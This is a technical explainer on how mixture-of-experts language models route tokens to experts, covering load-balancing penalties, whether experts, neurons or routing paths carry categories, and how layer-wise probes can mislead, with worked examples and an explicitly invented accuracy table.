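The training penalty for uneven expert use offers another reason why some models have experts for kinds of token but not for topics. Wang and colleagues analyse its effect by writing each hidden state as

h = μ + ξ

where μ is the part that all tokens in the batch share and ξ is the part that distinguishes one token from another. The scores are then Rμ + Rξ. If Rμ is higher for some experts than for others, it pushes every token towards the same experts, and the load becomes uneven.

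In the four-expert layer, the average of "blue" and "seven" is μ = (1, 1, 1). The original router gives this vector a score of 2 for all four experts, so only the difference between the words affects routing. The altered router gives it scores of 4, 3, 1 and 0, so both words go to experts 1 and 2, and experts 3 and 4 receive neither. A balancing penalty pushes training away from the altered router and towards the original.

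Proposition 2 in the same paper generalises this by showing that if a router nearly minimises a simplified balancing penalty, Rμ must have almost the same value for every expert. The proof assumes that scores are close to zero and that the router is trained only for balance, so real training should weaken the shared direction but not remove it completely.

Measurements of gpt-oss-20b fit this prediction. Its hidden states became more alike with depth, but after layer 11 its router scores did not, because the router responded only weakly to the direction that the tokens shared. Wang and colleagues saw no such suppression in Trinity Mini and Moonlight, two models that balance their experts without a penalty. However, the lack of a penalty may not explain the difference, because the developers of these two models also used a different optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters. Trinity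 Mini's hidden states also did not become more alike with depth, so its router had less to suppress.

Tokens in a large, mixed batch may have little in common beyond what all text shares. But if a small batch contains only computer code, a load-balancing penalty applied within that batch spreads code over all the experts. A similar effect may have kept the multilingual version of ST-MoE from developing language experts. Specialization by token category should be less affected, since even a small batch of code contains words, digits and punctuation that the router can send to different experts.

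Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, trained otherwise identical models with the penalty calculated either over a few sequences at a time or over the whole batch of several hundred. With the small groups, the router used most experts about equally often on English literature, and no expert's selection frequency on code or mathematics exceeded 0.15. With the whole batch, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. Qiu and colleagues think the usual practice of balancing over small groups partly explains why studies of Mixtral and OpenMoE found patterns for tokens but not for topics.

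Balancing over the whole batch also improved prediction. In their smallest model, perplexity fell from 8.167 with groups of four sequences to 8.038 with groups of 512. To test whether the number of tokens or their variety caused this, the researchers calculated the penalty on a random sample from the whole batch, no larger than a small group. Perplexity was almost as low, at 8.041, so the gain came from variety. This control measured only prediction, but it supports the idea that uniform batches are the problem.

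### Unrelated prompts in the late layers

Late layers do not always follow either pattern. When Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon, its late layers used nearly the same experts equally often for both.

The overlap might simply reflect the same mix of nouns, verbs and commas in both texts. But another test suggests that most experts in the last two layers contributed little. Using one handwritten paragraph, the researchers identified the 12 most used of the 32 experts in each of these layers and removed the other 20. The model's average prediction error on prompts about four different topics rose by less than 10 per cent.

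As the model generated its answer to the exam question, its expert use diverged from that for the Wimbledon passage, and this began sooner in later layers. Removing the same 20 experts during the answer made the model's predictions much worse. An expert that seems irrelevant while the model processes a prompt may therefore be important when the model generates text.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the late layers are preparing the reply. Answers from gpt-oss-20b begin with the same marker and often a stock phrase such as "We need to", regardless of the question. The collapse was weaker without the special formatting that marks a conversation, and they saw nothing comparable in a version of ERNIE-4.5 that does not write out its reasoning first. It is less clear why the start of the reply should affect routing in the middle of a prompt, where the next token is still part of the prompt. One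 possibility is that the last stages of training score only the model's replies, and so would do little to train the late layers to predict the user's text.

Most of the studies of token categories recorded routing on existing text, so their late-layer results may not apply to model-generated text. Subject matter also predicts routing poorly in generated text. When three mixture-of-experts models processed solutions to the same mathematics problem written by two different language models, only about 60 per cent of the busiest experts were the same, no more than for one language model's solutions to two different problems.

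### What differs between models

The first sparse layer comes at different stages of processing in different models. OLMoE's first router receives the embedding after a single attention step. DeepSeek-V2-Lite begins with a dense layer, so its first router receives a hidden state that has already been through two attention steps and a dense network. Even if both routers worked the same way, context would have had more opportunity to affect routing in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

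*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the opposite arrangement, in which the dense layers at the start of the previous model are replaced with sparse layers that use hash routing, the fixed assignment of vocabulary entries to experts that Roller and colleagues had tested. Context cannot affect the choice of expert in these layers. A table of routing frequencies for these layers would show perfect specialisation by token, but it would contain no information about what the model had learned about colours.

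Shared experts also complicate comparisons because they process every token and so never appear in routing records. The same is true of the fixed network beside each sparse layer in OpenMoE. Shared experts don't seem to determine whether meaning affects routing, since Olson and colleagues found the effect in the DeepSeek and Llama models, which have them, and in Mixtral, which has none. The number of experts chosen per token also affects the measurements. Llama 4 chooses only one, so the overlap between two tokens at any layer is either complete or zero, and the results are much noisier.

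Unlike most of these models, Mixtral was probably built from a trained dense model. *OpenMoE* found no strong token-bound pattern in Mixtral and suggested that its developers had copied the dense model's feed-forward network into every expert, a method called upcycling. If all the experts are identical at the start, the router's choice makes no difference, so nothing initially pushes "ed" towards one expert over another. The dense model would also have learned to use context before any router existed. *OLMoE* gives the same explanation. But the explanation rests on a single model whose training history is partly guesswork, and nobody seems to have compared the routing of upcycled and newly trained models that are otherwise the same.

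## Is a category handled by one expert, by several, or by a path through the layers?

A category rarely has its own expert. Its tokens usually go to several experts in a layer, and most of those experts also receive unrelated tokens. A token's routing path, the sequence of experts it visits across the layers, identifies its category much more precisely than any single expert does. Researchers still disagree about which unit best describes how a model works, partly because some measure what experts output and others measure how routers select experts.

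### Concepts inside a single expert

Herbst and colleagues argue that the expert is the right unit. Their argument starts with an expert's neurons, the units inside its feed-forward network. An expert typically turns a hidden state h into an update in two steps:

a = Swish(W₁h) ⊙ (W₂h)

E(h) = W₃a

The first step multiplies h by two different matrices. It then applies Swish, a smooth function that shrinks negative numbers towards zero, to one of the results and multiplies that by the other result entry by entry (⊙). Each entry of a is the activation of one neuron, and an OLMoE expert has 1,024 neurons. The second step converts these activations into the expert's output.

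To find out how many neurons it takes to detect a concept, Herbst and colleagues used k-sparse probing. For each neuron j, they compared its average activation on tokens with the concept and on tokens without it:

dⱼ = |mean(aⱼ with the concept) − mean(aⱼ without it)|

They kept the k neurons with the largest differences and trained a linear probe on those alone. If one neuron is enough for a high score, it probably responds mainly to that concept, but if the probe needs 64, the information is more spread out.

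Herbst and colleagues tested 58 concepts, covering parts of speech, code, ordinary text and LaTeX, in 12 models, with k ranging from 1 to 64 neurons. Sparse models scored higher on nearly every concept than dense models that use a similar number of parameters per token, and the gap was widest with a single neuron. OLMoE also beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many parameters per token. Among the sparse models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 6 per cent of its experts for each token, did better than Mixtral, which uses 25 per cent. They conclude that sparse routing makes neurons more monosemantic, meaning that each responds to fewer unrelated concepts.

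### Two advantages for the sparse models

The comparison favoured the sparse models in two ways. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported only each model's best score from any probe. That was the best of 32 probes in a dense model with 32 layers, but the best of 1,024 in OLMoE, which has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers. The experts' scores were also noisier, because each probe used only the tokens that the router had sent to that expert. Out of 5,000 tokens, an average OLMoE expert would receive 625, and its probe would be tested on a quarter of these, about 156, compared with 1,250 for a dense layer.

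Suppose every probe has a true accuracy of 80 per cent and their errors are independent. By luck alone, the best of 1,024 probes would then score about 90 per cent on 156 tokens, while the best of 32 would score about 82 per cent on 1,250. This upward bias is probably smaller in practice, because probes tested on the same tokens tend to share some errors. But the bias grows with the number of experts, and Mixtral has 256 in all, OLMoE has 1,024 and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144. Luck would therefore produce some of the trend that Herbst and colleagues attribute to sparser routing.

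The router's filtering gave the sparse models a second advantage. Half of the original 5,000 tokens had the concept, but the router can change that proportion among the tokens each expert receives. If 90 per cent of an expert's tokens have the concept, a probe that labels every token as having it gets an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on the balanced tokens of a dense model. A high score may therefore reflect the router's sorting, even if the chosen neuron adds nothing. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a first filter, but their main text doesn't mention rebalancing the filtered tokens.

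*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) suggests that much of the apparent selectivity of expert neurons in two mixture-of-experts models came from sorting the tokens first. The neurons' strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but the neurons looked almost as selective when the researchers sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. A fairer version of the comparison by Herbst and colleagues would also sort a dense model's tokens into clusters, test its neurons within each cluster, and choose the best probe on one set of tokens before scoring it on another.

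### Labels for whole experts

If an expert's neurons each have one job and the router sends it a narrow range of tokens, the expert as a whole should have a role that someone can describe. Herbst and colleagues tested this with their expert labels. To choose the text for each label, they scored every token by the length of the expert's weighted update,

gᵢ ‖Eᵢ(h)‖

and had a language model write the label from the 20 passages with the highest peaks and the three tokens that the expert promoted most at each peak. In a separate test, a language model used the label to distinguish ten new passages in which the expert was active from ten in which other experts in the same layer were. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, compared with 0.67 for always answering yes.

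Many of the labels describe narrow tasks. Expert 57 at layer 1 of OLMoE responds to chemical and biological word endings such as "-amine" and "-ase", and expert 17 at layer 15 closes brackets in LaTeX. An expert in ERNIE-4.5 responds to "and" in "boots and the like" and promotes "like". Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform tasks like these rather than covering whole subjects such as biology.

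They support this conclusion by measuring which words OLMoE's experts promote. In late layers, an expert's output differed from the layer's average much more when they divided the vocabulary into 5,000 clusters than when they divided it into ten. But a finer division tends to increase the measured difference between any two distributions, because differences inside a broad cluster no longer cancel out. Some of this gap would therefore appear even if the experts did specialise by subject.

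To test whether labelled experts affect predictions, Herbst and colleagues wrote 20 short texts for each of 30 OLMoE experts. Each text had a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word that the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger was "the" and the target was "room". They used direct logit attribution to rank all 64 experts in the layer by their contribution to the target's score, and in most cases the labelled expert ranked first or at least in the top eight.

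The top eight is an easy standard to meet. OLMoE selects only eight experts for each token and the other 56 contribute zero, so any selected expert that raises the target's score at all is in the top eight. The control texts, which Herbst and colleagues had written for other experts, are also less informative than they seem, because the router left out the labelled expert in 80 per cent of these cases but would leave out an average OLMoE expert 87.5 per cent of the time. The better evidence is that the router consistently chose the expert on texts that matched its label. The researchers did not block an expert to see whether the prediction changed.

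### Experts as bundles of unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues argue that most experts handle a mixture of unrelated things. One expert they describe was active on "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs", and another on medical conditions and electronic components.

They give two reasons to expect such mixtures. First, text contains far more fine-grained topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. Second, topics such as spices and preprocessor directives rarely occur together, so one expert can learn to process both with little interference. Load balancing within small batches also makes mixtures more likely because it spreads each subject over all the experts.

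To identify what the routers respond to, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rebuild a hidden state from a few entries in a large dictionary:

z = TopK(A(h − b) + c)

ĥ = Dz + b

Training adjusts the matrices A and D and the vectors b and c to make ĥ as close as possible to h. TopK keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of D is the direction that the feature adds to the hidden state. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. For gpt-oss-20b, the dictionary had 131,072 features, with 64 or 128 active on a typical token. The method suits routers because each router score splits into contributions from the features.

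Lasy and colleagues then estimated how much each feature helped an expert get selected. An expert's margin is its own score minus the score it has to beat, which is the k-th highest among the other experts. In the four-expert layer from the first section, which uses two experts per token, expert 1 scores 4 for "blue" and the others score 0, 3 and 1. The second highest of those is 1, so expert 1 has a margin of 3. If a colour feature supplies (2, 0, 0) of the hidden state (2, 0, 1), removing it would change the four scores to 0, 0, 1 and 1. Expert 1's margin would fall to −1 and the router would no longer select it, so the feature contributes 4 to the margin. The researchers estimated these contributions from gradients, which is much faster than removing features one at a time. They favoured features that contributed more when the router chose the expert than when it did not.

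The figure of about 11 groups per expert, mentioned in the first section, comes from sorting descriptions of these features by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert had one coherent domain, its 20 best features should all fall into a single cluster. If the features were a random selection and the clusters were of equal size, the 20 would occupy

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

clusters on average. The actual averages were 11.3 at layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 at layer 15 of OLMoE. An expert's features are thus more alike than a random set, but far too varied for one narrow domain.

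However, a prediction of exactly one cluster is very strict. A medical expert could easily have features in separate clusters for diseases, drugs and anatomy. The researchers also assigned each feature to only one expert. If several experts responded to colour words, each colour feature would appear on only one expert's list, and less relevant features might take its place on the others. Finally, the clusters depend on what the descriptions mean, so an expert for nouns that follow a number could look like a mixture if its features were about prices, ages and distances. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by shared meaning or by the computation that the tokens need.

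### How well explanations predict routing

Lasy and colleagues next had a language model turn each expert's best 45 features into a written explanation. A second language model used the explanation to judge 100 new passages. The router had chosen the expert for at least one token in 15 of these passages and for none in the other 85. The table gives the average F1 scores.

| Basis for the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
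|---|---|---|
| Always predicting selection | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Explanation from passages with the highest router scores | 0.42 | Not reported |
| Explanation from sparse autoencoder features | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The gap between 0.49 and 0.30 combines two improvements, because the frequency-list predictions did not use a language model. Explanations that a language model wrote from ordinary passages scored 0.42. Much of the routing also remains unexplained. With 64 active features, the explanations identified 64 per cent of the passages in which the router had chosen the expert, and fewer than half of their positive predictions were correct.

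The labels from Herbst and colleagues did much worse here than in their own test, where most scored above 0.8. Part of the drop comes from the change in the mixture of passages, which lowers the score for always answering yes from 0.67 to 0.26. Lasy and colleagues also asked the second language model to apply the explanations more strictly. The two tests also measure different things, because Herbst and colleagues chose passages in which an expert made its largest updates, while Lasy and colleagues chose passages in which the router had selected the expert, however small the update.

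An expert can look specialised by its output and mixed by its input, because it may make large updates for one kind of token and small ones for most of the others it receives. A label based on the large updates would miss much of what the router sends it. For 19 per cent of OLMoE's experts, the labels were so narrow that they scored zero on the routing test. Such an expert can also have monosemantic neurons. A gpt-oss-20b expert has 2,880 neurons, enough for some to respond only to spices and others only to preprocessor directives.

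### How a path can be specific when its experts are not

Even when each expert handles several categories, a token's path through the layers can identify its category if the mix of categories in each expert changes from layer to layer. The table shows which expert receives each category in an example with two layers of two experts each.

| | Numerals | Colours | Names | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
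| First layer | Expert 1 | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 2 |
| Second layer | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |

Every expert receives two categories, but each of the four paths carries only one. If the categories are equally common, a researcher who looked at either layer alone would find a lift of 2 for numerals but no expert that handles only numerals. The same effect helps to explain why Antoine and colleagues could predict part of speech much better from whole paths than single experts would allow.

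Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, argue that trained models work in this way. They first separated the part of each hidden state that can affect the router's choice from the part that cannot.

A singular value decomposition rewrites the router's matrix as

R = UΣVᵀ

where the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together span the rows of R. Projecting the hidden state onto these directions gives the router-visible part, and the remainder is the router-blind part:

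h(visible) = VVᵀh

h(blind) = h − VVᵀh

Because the columns of V are perpendicular and have length 1, VᵀV is the identity matrix, so

R h(blind) = UΣ(Vᵀh − VᵀVVᵀh) = UΣ(Vᵀh − Vᵀh) = 0

Nothing in the blind part can change the scores at that layer.

The altered router from the first section, for example, has rows (0, 0, 4), (0, 0, 3), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0), so only the third coordinate affects the scores. The hidden states of "blue", (2, 0, 1), and "seven", (0, 2, 1), have the same visible part, (0, 0, 1), and differ only in their blind parts, which are (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0).

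In real models, the visible part has at most one dimension per expert, or at most 32 of 2,880 dimensions in gpt-oss-20b and 128 of 2,048 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

### What each part contains

In six mixture-of-experts models, Ye and colleagues trained probes on each part to predict which expert would have the highest score, both at the same layer and at the next one. Their approximate accuracies were:

| | Same layer | Next layer |
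|---|---|---|
| Router-visible part | 99% | 35% |
| Router-blind part | 67% | 65–75% |

The blind part cannot influence the router's choice of experts at the same layer, but it still predicts that choice fairly well because both parts come from the same token and context. It predicts the next layer's choice better than the visible part does. Ye and colleagues infer that experts use the blind part to compute what the next router can use.

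They exaggerate when they describe the visible part as carrying almost no information about the next choice. Random guessing among 32 to 128 experts would be right 1 to 3 per cent of the time, so an accuracy of 35 per cent is substantial. The blind part also has between 15 and 89 times as many dimensions, depending on the model, which gives a probe many more inputs to use. It would have been fairer to compare the visible part with a random part of the hidden state that has the same number of dimensions.

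Similar caution applies to the finding that the visible part changes from layer to layer. The blind parts of neighbouring layers had a cosine similarity of about 0.75 to 0.90 over most of the depth, while the visible parts were much less alike. But each layer has its own router with its own visible directions, so the visible part would change even if the hidden state stayed the same.

Ye and colleagues also measured how much information each part contained about a token's language, its position in the text and its identity (for the 100 most common tokens). In every model, the blind part contained most of this information. The difference between the parts was greatest in the middle layers and smaller in the early and late layers. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that the embedding's direct influence on routing fades after the first layers.

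The token may still have some influence in the middle of the model. Hayashi and colleagues found that two positions there shared about two more experts when they had the same token. The results are also compatible with routing by category. A router could respond to a direction that all numerals share, even without information about which numeral it has received. Ye and colleagues did not probe for such categories.

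### Tokens that share a path

To examine paths, Ye and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text through gpt-oss-20b. They recorded the highest-scoring expert at each layer from 8 to 16 and grouped tokens with identical paths. Many groups combined related words from different languages. One contained "overseas" and two Chinese equivalents, and another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and "grasa", Spanish for "fat". A third consisted of brand names such as Adidas and McDonald.

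Nine layers with 32 experts each allow about 35 trillion paths. Two tokens on the same path had the same first-choice expert in all nine layers, so their similarity is not surprising. The researchers say that thousands of groups were as coherent as their examples, but they do not report what share of the 10 million tokens those groups contained. A broad category such as numerals or personal names would probably be spread over a great many paths.

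They also tested whether the visible part was the source of these groups. At each of the nine layers, they used k-means to sort the tokens into 32 clusters based on the visible part, the blind part or the whole hidden state. They then grouped tokens that shared a cluster at all nine layers. Ten tokens drawn from a group included an average of 4.3 distinct tokens when the clusters were based on the visible part, 1.4 for the whole hidden state and 1.1 for the blind part, whose groups mostly repeated a single token. In all three cases, an automated judge found at least 95 per cent of the groups interpretable.

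Even so, only 4.3 tokens in ten were distinct and the rest were repeats, so groups based on the visible part still depended considerably on token identity. The groups were also built from k-means clusters, which may not match the router's choices, so this test supports the claim about expert paths only indirectly.

A more visual example follows 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Colons in Python type annotations, before lists and in clock times took clearly different paths. The colon's function may not be the only cause, because these uses also come from different kinds of text, with different neighbouring tokens. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) makes a more uniform comparison at the marker that ends a reply. There, a Qwen model's routing still reflected which of ten mathematics problems it had been solving, with less than 5 per cent leakage between the neighbourhoods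 of different problems.

### Why a path can still reveal the token

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered much of the original text from the experts that gpt-oss-20b selected across all 24 layers. The full record of expert choices can therefore identify many tokens, even if routing in the middle layers depends little on which token is being processed.

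Both findings can hold because small amounts of information add up. A layer that selects four of 32 experts has 35,960 possible selections, which can carry at most 15.1 bits. Identifying one entry in a vocabulary of 201,088 takes up to 17.6 bits, so a single layer's selection could not always identify the token. The 24 layers together could carry up to 363 bits. Nuriyev and Kulp reduce this to 206 to account for how unevenly the model uses the possible selections. Much of that capacity goes to context, and some information is repeated across layers, but less than one bit per layer would be enough to identify the token if the bits did not overlap.

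The paths that Ye and colleagues grouped contain one expert from each of nine middle layers, whereas a full record contains four experts from every layer, including the first and last, where routing depends more on the token. One can therefore identify "seven" from the full record even if no layer has an expert for "seven" or for numerals.

### The case for single neurons

In autumn 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, argued for a smaller unit than the expert. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, and the two sides can have separate roles. The estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a dense model, and depends on how broadly one defines a job and how many weak activations one counts.

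Cammarata adds that dense and mixture-of-experts models seem roughly similar, and reports comparable results in models as large as Kimi K3. That similarity is hard to reconcile with the large gap that Herbst and colleagues found. The number of experts they searched and the router's filtering may explain some of the difference, though the two studies also measured different things.

Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers set the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations to zero in the experts chosen for each token, leaving 320 of 4,096 neurons per layer, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. However, inneratom-ai points out that the shared expert kept all its neurons. With those included, the model was using about 18 per cent of its active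 neurons. When the researchers ranked all the neurons together, keeping 12 per cent of them produced the same rise in error.

Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role. Written descriptions predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire, although the comparison was with random text, which is probably easy to rule out. It is not clear whether the router's sorting makes these neurons look cleaner than they are. inneratom-ai has not repeated the k-means test on this model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token than in the two models tested.

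If the neuron is the right unit for locating a category, it matters less that one expert handles several categories. The expert that receives most colour words could also receive words for spices, with different neurons responding to each.

Judging neurons by the text that activates them can also make them seem more mixed than they are. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, a dense model, promoted "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. Lasy and colleagues grouped features by the text that activates them, so some of the experts they describe as mixtures may also be more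 unified in what they add to the residual stream.

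## What does a probe trained at each layer measure?

A probe trained at one layer measures how well a simple rule can recover a category from the hidden states there. In a layer sweep, researchers train a separate probe at every layer and plot accuracy against depth. The curve shows where a category is easiest to decode, which may not be where the model computed it. Differences in the scale and geometry of the hidden states can also change the curve's shape.

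### Running a sweep

Suppose a researcher wants to compare colours, names and numerals in a model with 24 layers. The researcher runs labelled text through the model and saves each labelled token's embedding and its hidden state at every layer, then fits the probes on most of the tokens and tests them on the rest. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a typical method, which uses logistic regression at each layer and an 80/20 train/test split.

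For one category at layer l, the probe is the logistic classifier from the first section:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wₗ·h + bₗ)))

Fitting the probe means finding the weights wₗ and the constant bₗ that minimise

−(1/N) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] + λ‖wₗ‖²

over the N training tokens, where y is 1 for tokens in the category and 0 for the others. The first part punishes confident mistakes. If the colour probe gives a token a probability of 0.88, the token adds 0.13 to the sum if it is a colour word and 2.12 if it isn't. The second part keeps the weights small, which makes the probe less likely to fit accidents of the training sample.

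The researcher then scores each probe on the test tokens. The next table gives invented accuracies for an example with 1,000 test tokens for each category. Half of those tokens belong to the category, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Invented accuracy (%) | Embedding | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 97.2 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 98.0 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 96.1 |
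| Names | 81.0 | 90.5 | 95.2 | 95.6 | 94.9 | 93.0 | 89.7 |
| Numerals | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 98.8 |

Someone who looked only for the highest number in each row would place numerals at layer 4, colours at layer 8 and names at layer 12. But most of these peaks mean nothing. When the true accuracy is 98 per cent, the standard error on 1,000 tokens is

√(0.98 × 0.02 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0044

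or 0.44 percentage points, so the colour scores from layer 4 to layer 20 could all reflect the same true accuracy. The only large change is that names become much easier to decode after the embedding.

### Before any layer has acted

A probe trained on the embeddings scores 99.6 per cent on numerals because the token alone is nearly always enough to identify them. A probe can reach such a score by memorising words, so careful studies also test it on words that were not in its training data.

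Probe accuracy for names starts lower because whether some words are names depends on context. If "Brown" is a surname in 60 per cent of its occurrences, no probe on the embedding can classify it correctly more than 60 per cent of the time. The rise from 81 to 95.6 per cent is therefore the most informative result in the table about the model's processing.

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes at each layer of 25 language models. At the first layers, linear probes identified an English word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", with 0.8 to 1.0 accuracy. Probes trained on arbitrary labels did about as well, so these scores show little more than that different words have different vectors.

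Unlike text, speech doesn't arrive already sorted into vocabulary entries. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) reports results from linear probes across the layers of Gemma 4 12B, which can take audio as input. Individual speech sounds were only weakly decodable from the embeddings and were easiest to decode at layer 11. The F1 score then fell to 0.13 at layer 24 and 0.08 at layer 48. The early rise suggests that the first layers helped make the sounds identifiable.

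### Why the peak layer may not have computed the category

The residual stream carries information forward, so a late layer can make a category easier to decode without adding information about it. Suppose layer 2 adds +1 to one coordinate for colour words and −1 for other words. Other updates have already added unrelated, normally distributed variation to that coordinate, with a standard deviation of 1. A probe that checks whether the coordinate is positive will be right 84 per cent of the time.

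Suppose layer 5 cancels half of the unrelated variation, raising accuracy to 98 per cent. Later layers then use the same coordinate for other purposes, which increases the standard deviation of the unrelated variation to 2 and lowers accuracy to 69 per cent. The accuracy curve peaks at layer 5, even though layer 2 computed the category. The later fall is also misleading, because the colour signal remains at full strength. This example assumes that the probe can't find the unrelated variation in other coordinates and subtract it.

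Some curves have no real peak. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) reports that probes for places and dates improve over the early layers and then level off around the middle of the model. Which layer scores highest on such a plateau depends on sampling error.

### Where published curves peak

The clearest evidence for peaks in the middle layers comes from *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2025). They tested 21 models on two retrieval tasks. In one, the model had to find the value paired with a given key in a list of 35 key-value pairs. In the other, it had to answer a question from 13 documents, one of which contained the answer. They trained a probe at each layer to predict the answer's position in the prompt from the hidden state of the prompt's last token.

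Accuracy peaked before the output in all 42 combinations of model and task, and between one-third and two-thirds of the way through the layers in 35 of them. The drop from peak to output varied widely. In Pythia-2.8B, accuracy on the document task fell from 64 per cent at layer 11 to 45 per cent at the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the key task was 100.0 per cent at layer 10 and 99.8 per cent at the output, so the location stayed readable through the remaining 22 layers. The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, peaked latest relative to its depth on both tasks, at layers 45 and 55 of 64.

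These results are a poor guide to categories such as colours or numerals. The category of "seven" is available from the start, but the last token of a prompt doesn't indicate where the answer is. The model has to compute that location from context and may not need it after retrieving the answer.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (June 2026) probed models from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families for token identity, a property that the token does determine by itself. At each layer, the probe mapped the hidden state to a new vector and compared its direction with the embedding of every vocabulary entry. Token identity was easiest to decode in the earliest layers and hardest around mid-depth. It became somewhat easier to decode in later layers, then harder again near the output.

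That recovery shows that information can still be present when the probe's score is low. In a decoder-only model, earlier positions never receive the current token, so they can supply only clues about which token was likely. Most of what the probe recovers in late layers must therefore have been present at mid-depth, in a form that a linear probe could not easily read.

A second test in the same study supports this conclusion. The researchers checked whether a sentence was closer to its paraphrase than to a sentence that shared most of its words but meant something else. Errors were most common in the middle layers where token identity was hardest to decode, so the words were still strongly shaping the hidden states there.

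A model can retain a token's category even when the token's exact identity becomes hard to decode. Li and Subramani also trained probes for inflection, meaning properties such as plural or past tense. In English, these probes had an accuracy of about 0.9 to 1.0 at every layer, while accuracy for base forms declined with depth. Li and Subramani acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, because there are far more base forms than inflections to choose from. A probe for numerals might likewise stay accurate at layers where "seven" and "eight" are hard to tell apart.

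Probes for the size of a number can show a different pattern across layers. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) used linear probes to recover numerical scores from the tokens that expressed them. The probes did poorly in the first third of the layers and best in the last third, where they explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. A score's digits already determine its value, so the later layers probably make the value easier for a linear probe to read rather than add new information.

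Hoang and colleagues, Li and Subramani, and the lexicality study did not test any mixture-of-experts models, so their curves may not hold for such models. Ye and colleagues trained probes on six mixture-of-experts models, but they compared the router-visible and router-blind parts of the hidden state and did not follow a token category from layer to layer.

### Probing what one layer adds

A probe on the residual stream measures everything that has accumulated so far. To find out what one layer contributes, a researcher can train a probe on that layer's update alone. The two probes can give opposite results. The table uses the hidden states from the first section, (2, 0, 1) for "blue" and (0, 2, 1) for "seven", and shows three updates that a layer might add.

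| What the layer does | Update for "blue" | Update for "seven" | Can a probe on the update separate them? | Can a probe on the stream afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the same vector to both | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | No | Yes |
| Strengthens the difference | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | Yes | Yes |
| Erases the difference | (−2, 0, 0) | (0, −2, 0) | Yes | No |

Probe scores are easiest to misread when a layer erases the category. The update identifies the category perfectly, because it must differ between the two words to remove the difference between them, but both words end up with the hidden state (0, 0, 1). A high score on an update therefore shows only that the update depends on the category. The researcher also has to compare probe scores on the stream before and after the layer to learn whether the layer made the category easier or harder to decode.

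Li and Subramani compared probes trained on the residual stream with probes trained on attention outputs. In the middle layers, probes for a word's base form had an accuracy of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 on the stream and 0.2 to 0.4 on attention outputs. We would expect this if the stream carries a word's identity forward while attention mainly brings in information from other positions. Probes for inflection had an accuracy of 0.7 to 1.0 on both, usually higher on the stream. Li and Subramani did not test the updates from feed-forward networks, where the experts would be in a mixture-of-experts model.

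### Experts have missing data

A researcher can probe a sparse layer's combined update as usual, because it exists for every token, but the activations inside one expert exist only for the tokens routed to it. In Kimi K3, which selects 16 of 896 experts, the average expert receives 1.8 per cent of tokens. Of 5,000 labelled colour words, it would receive about 89. An 80/20 split would leave 18 for testing, so each mistake would lower the measured accuracy by more than five percentage points.

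A larger sample would provide more tokens for each expert but wouldn't remove the selection bias. The router chooses experts according to the hidden state, so the tokens an expert receives differ systematically from those it misses. Suppose one expert receives "red", "blue" and "green", while another receives "rose", "amber" and "olive", which often aren't colours. A colour probe might score 99 per cent on the first expert's activations and 80 per cent on the second's. The second expert could still contribute more to identifying colours, because its probe had harder cases to classify. The same objection applies to the sparse probes that Herbst and colleagues trained inside experts.

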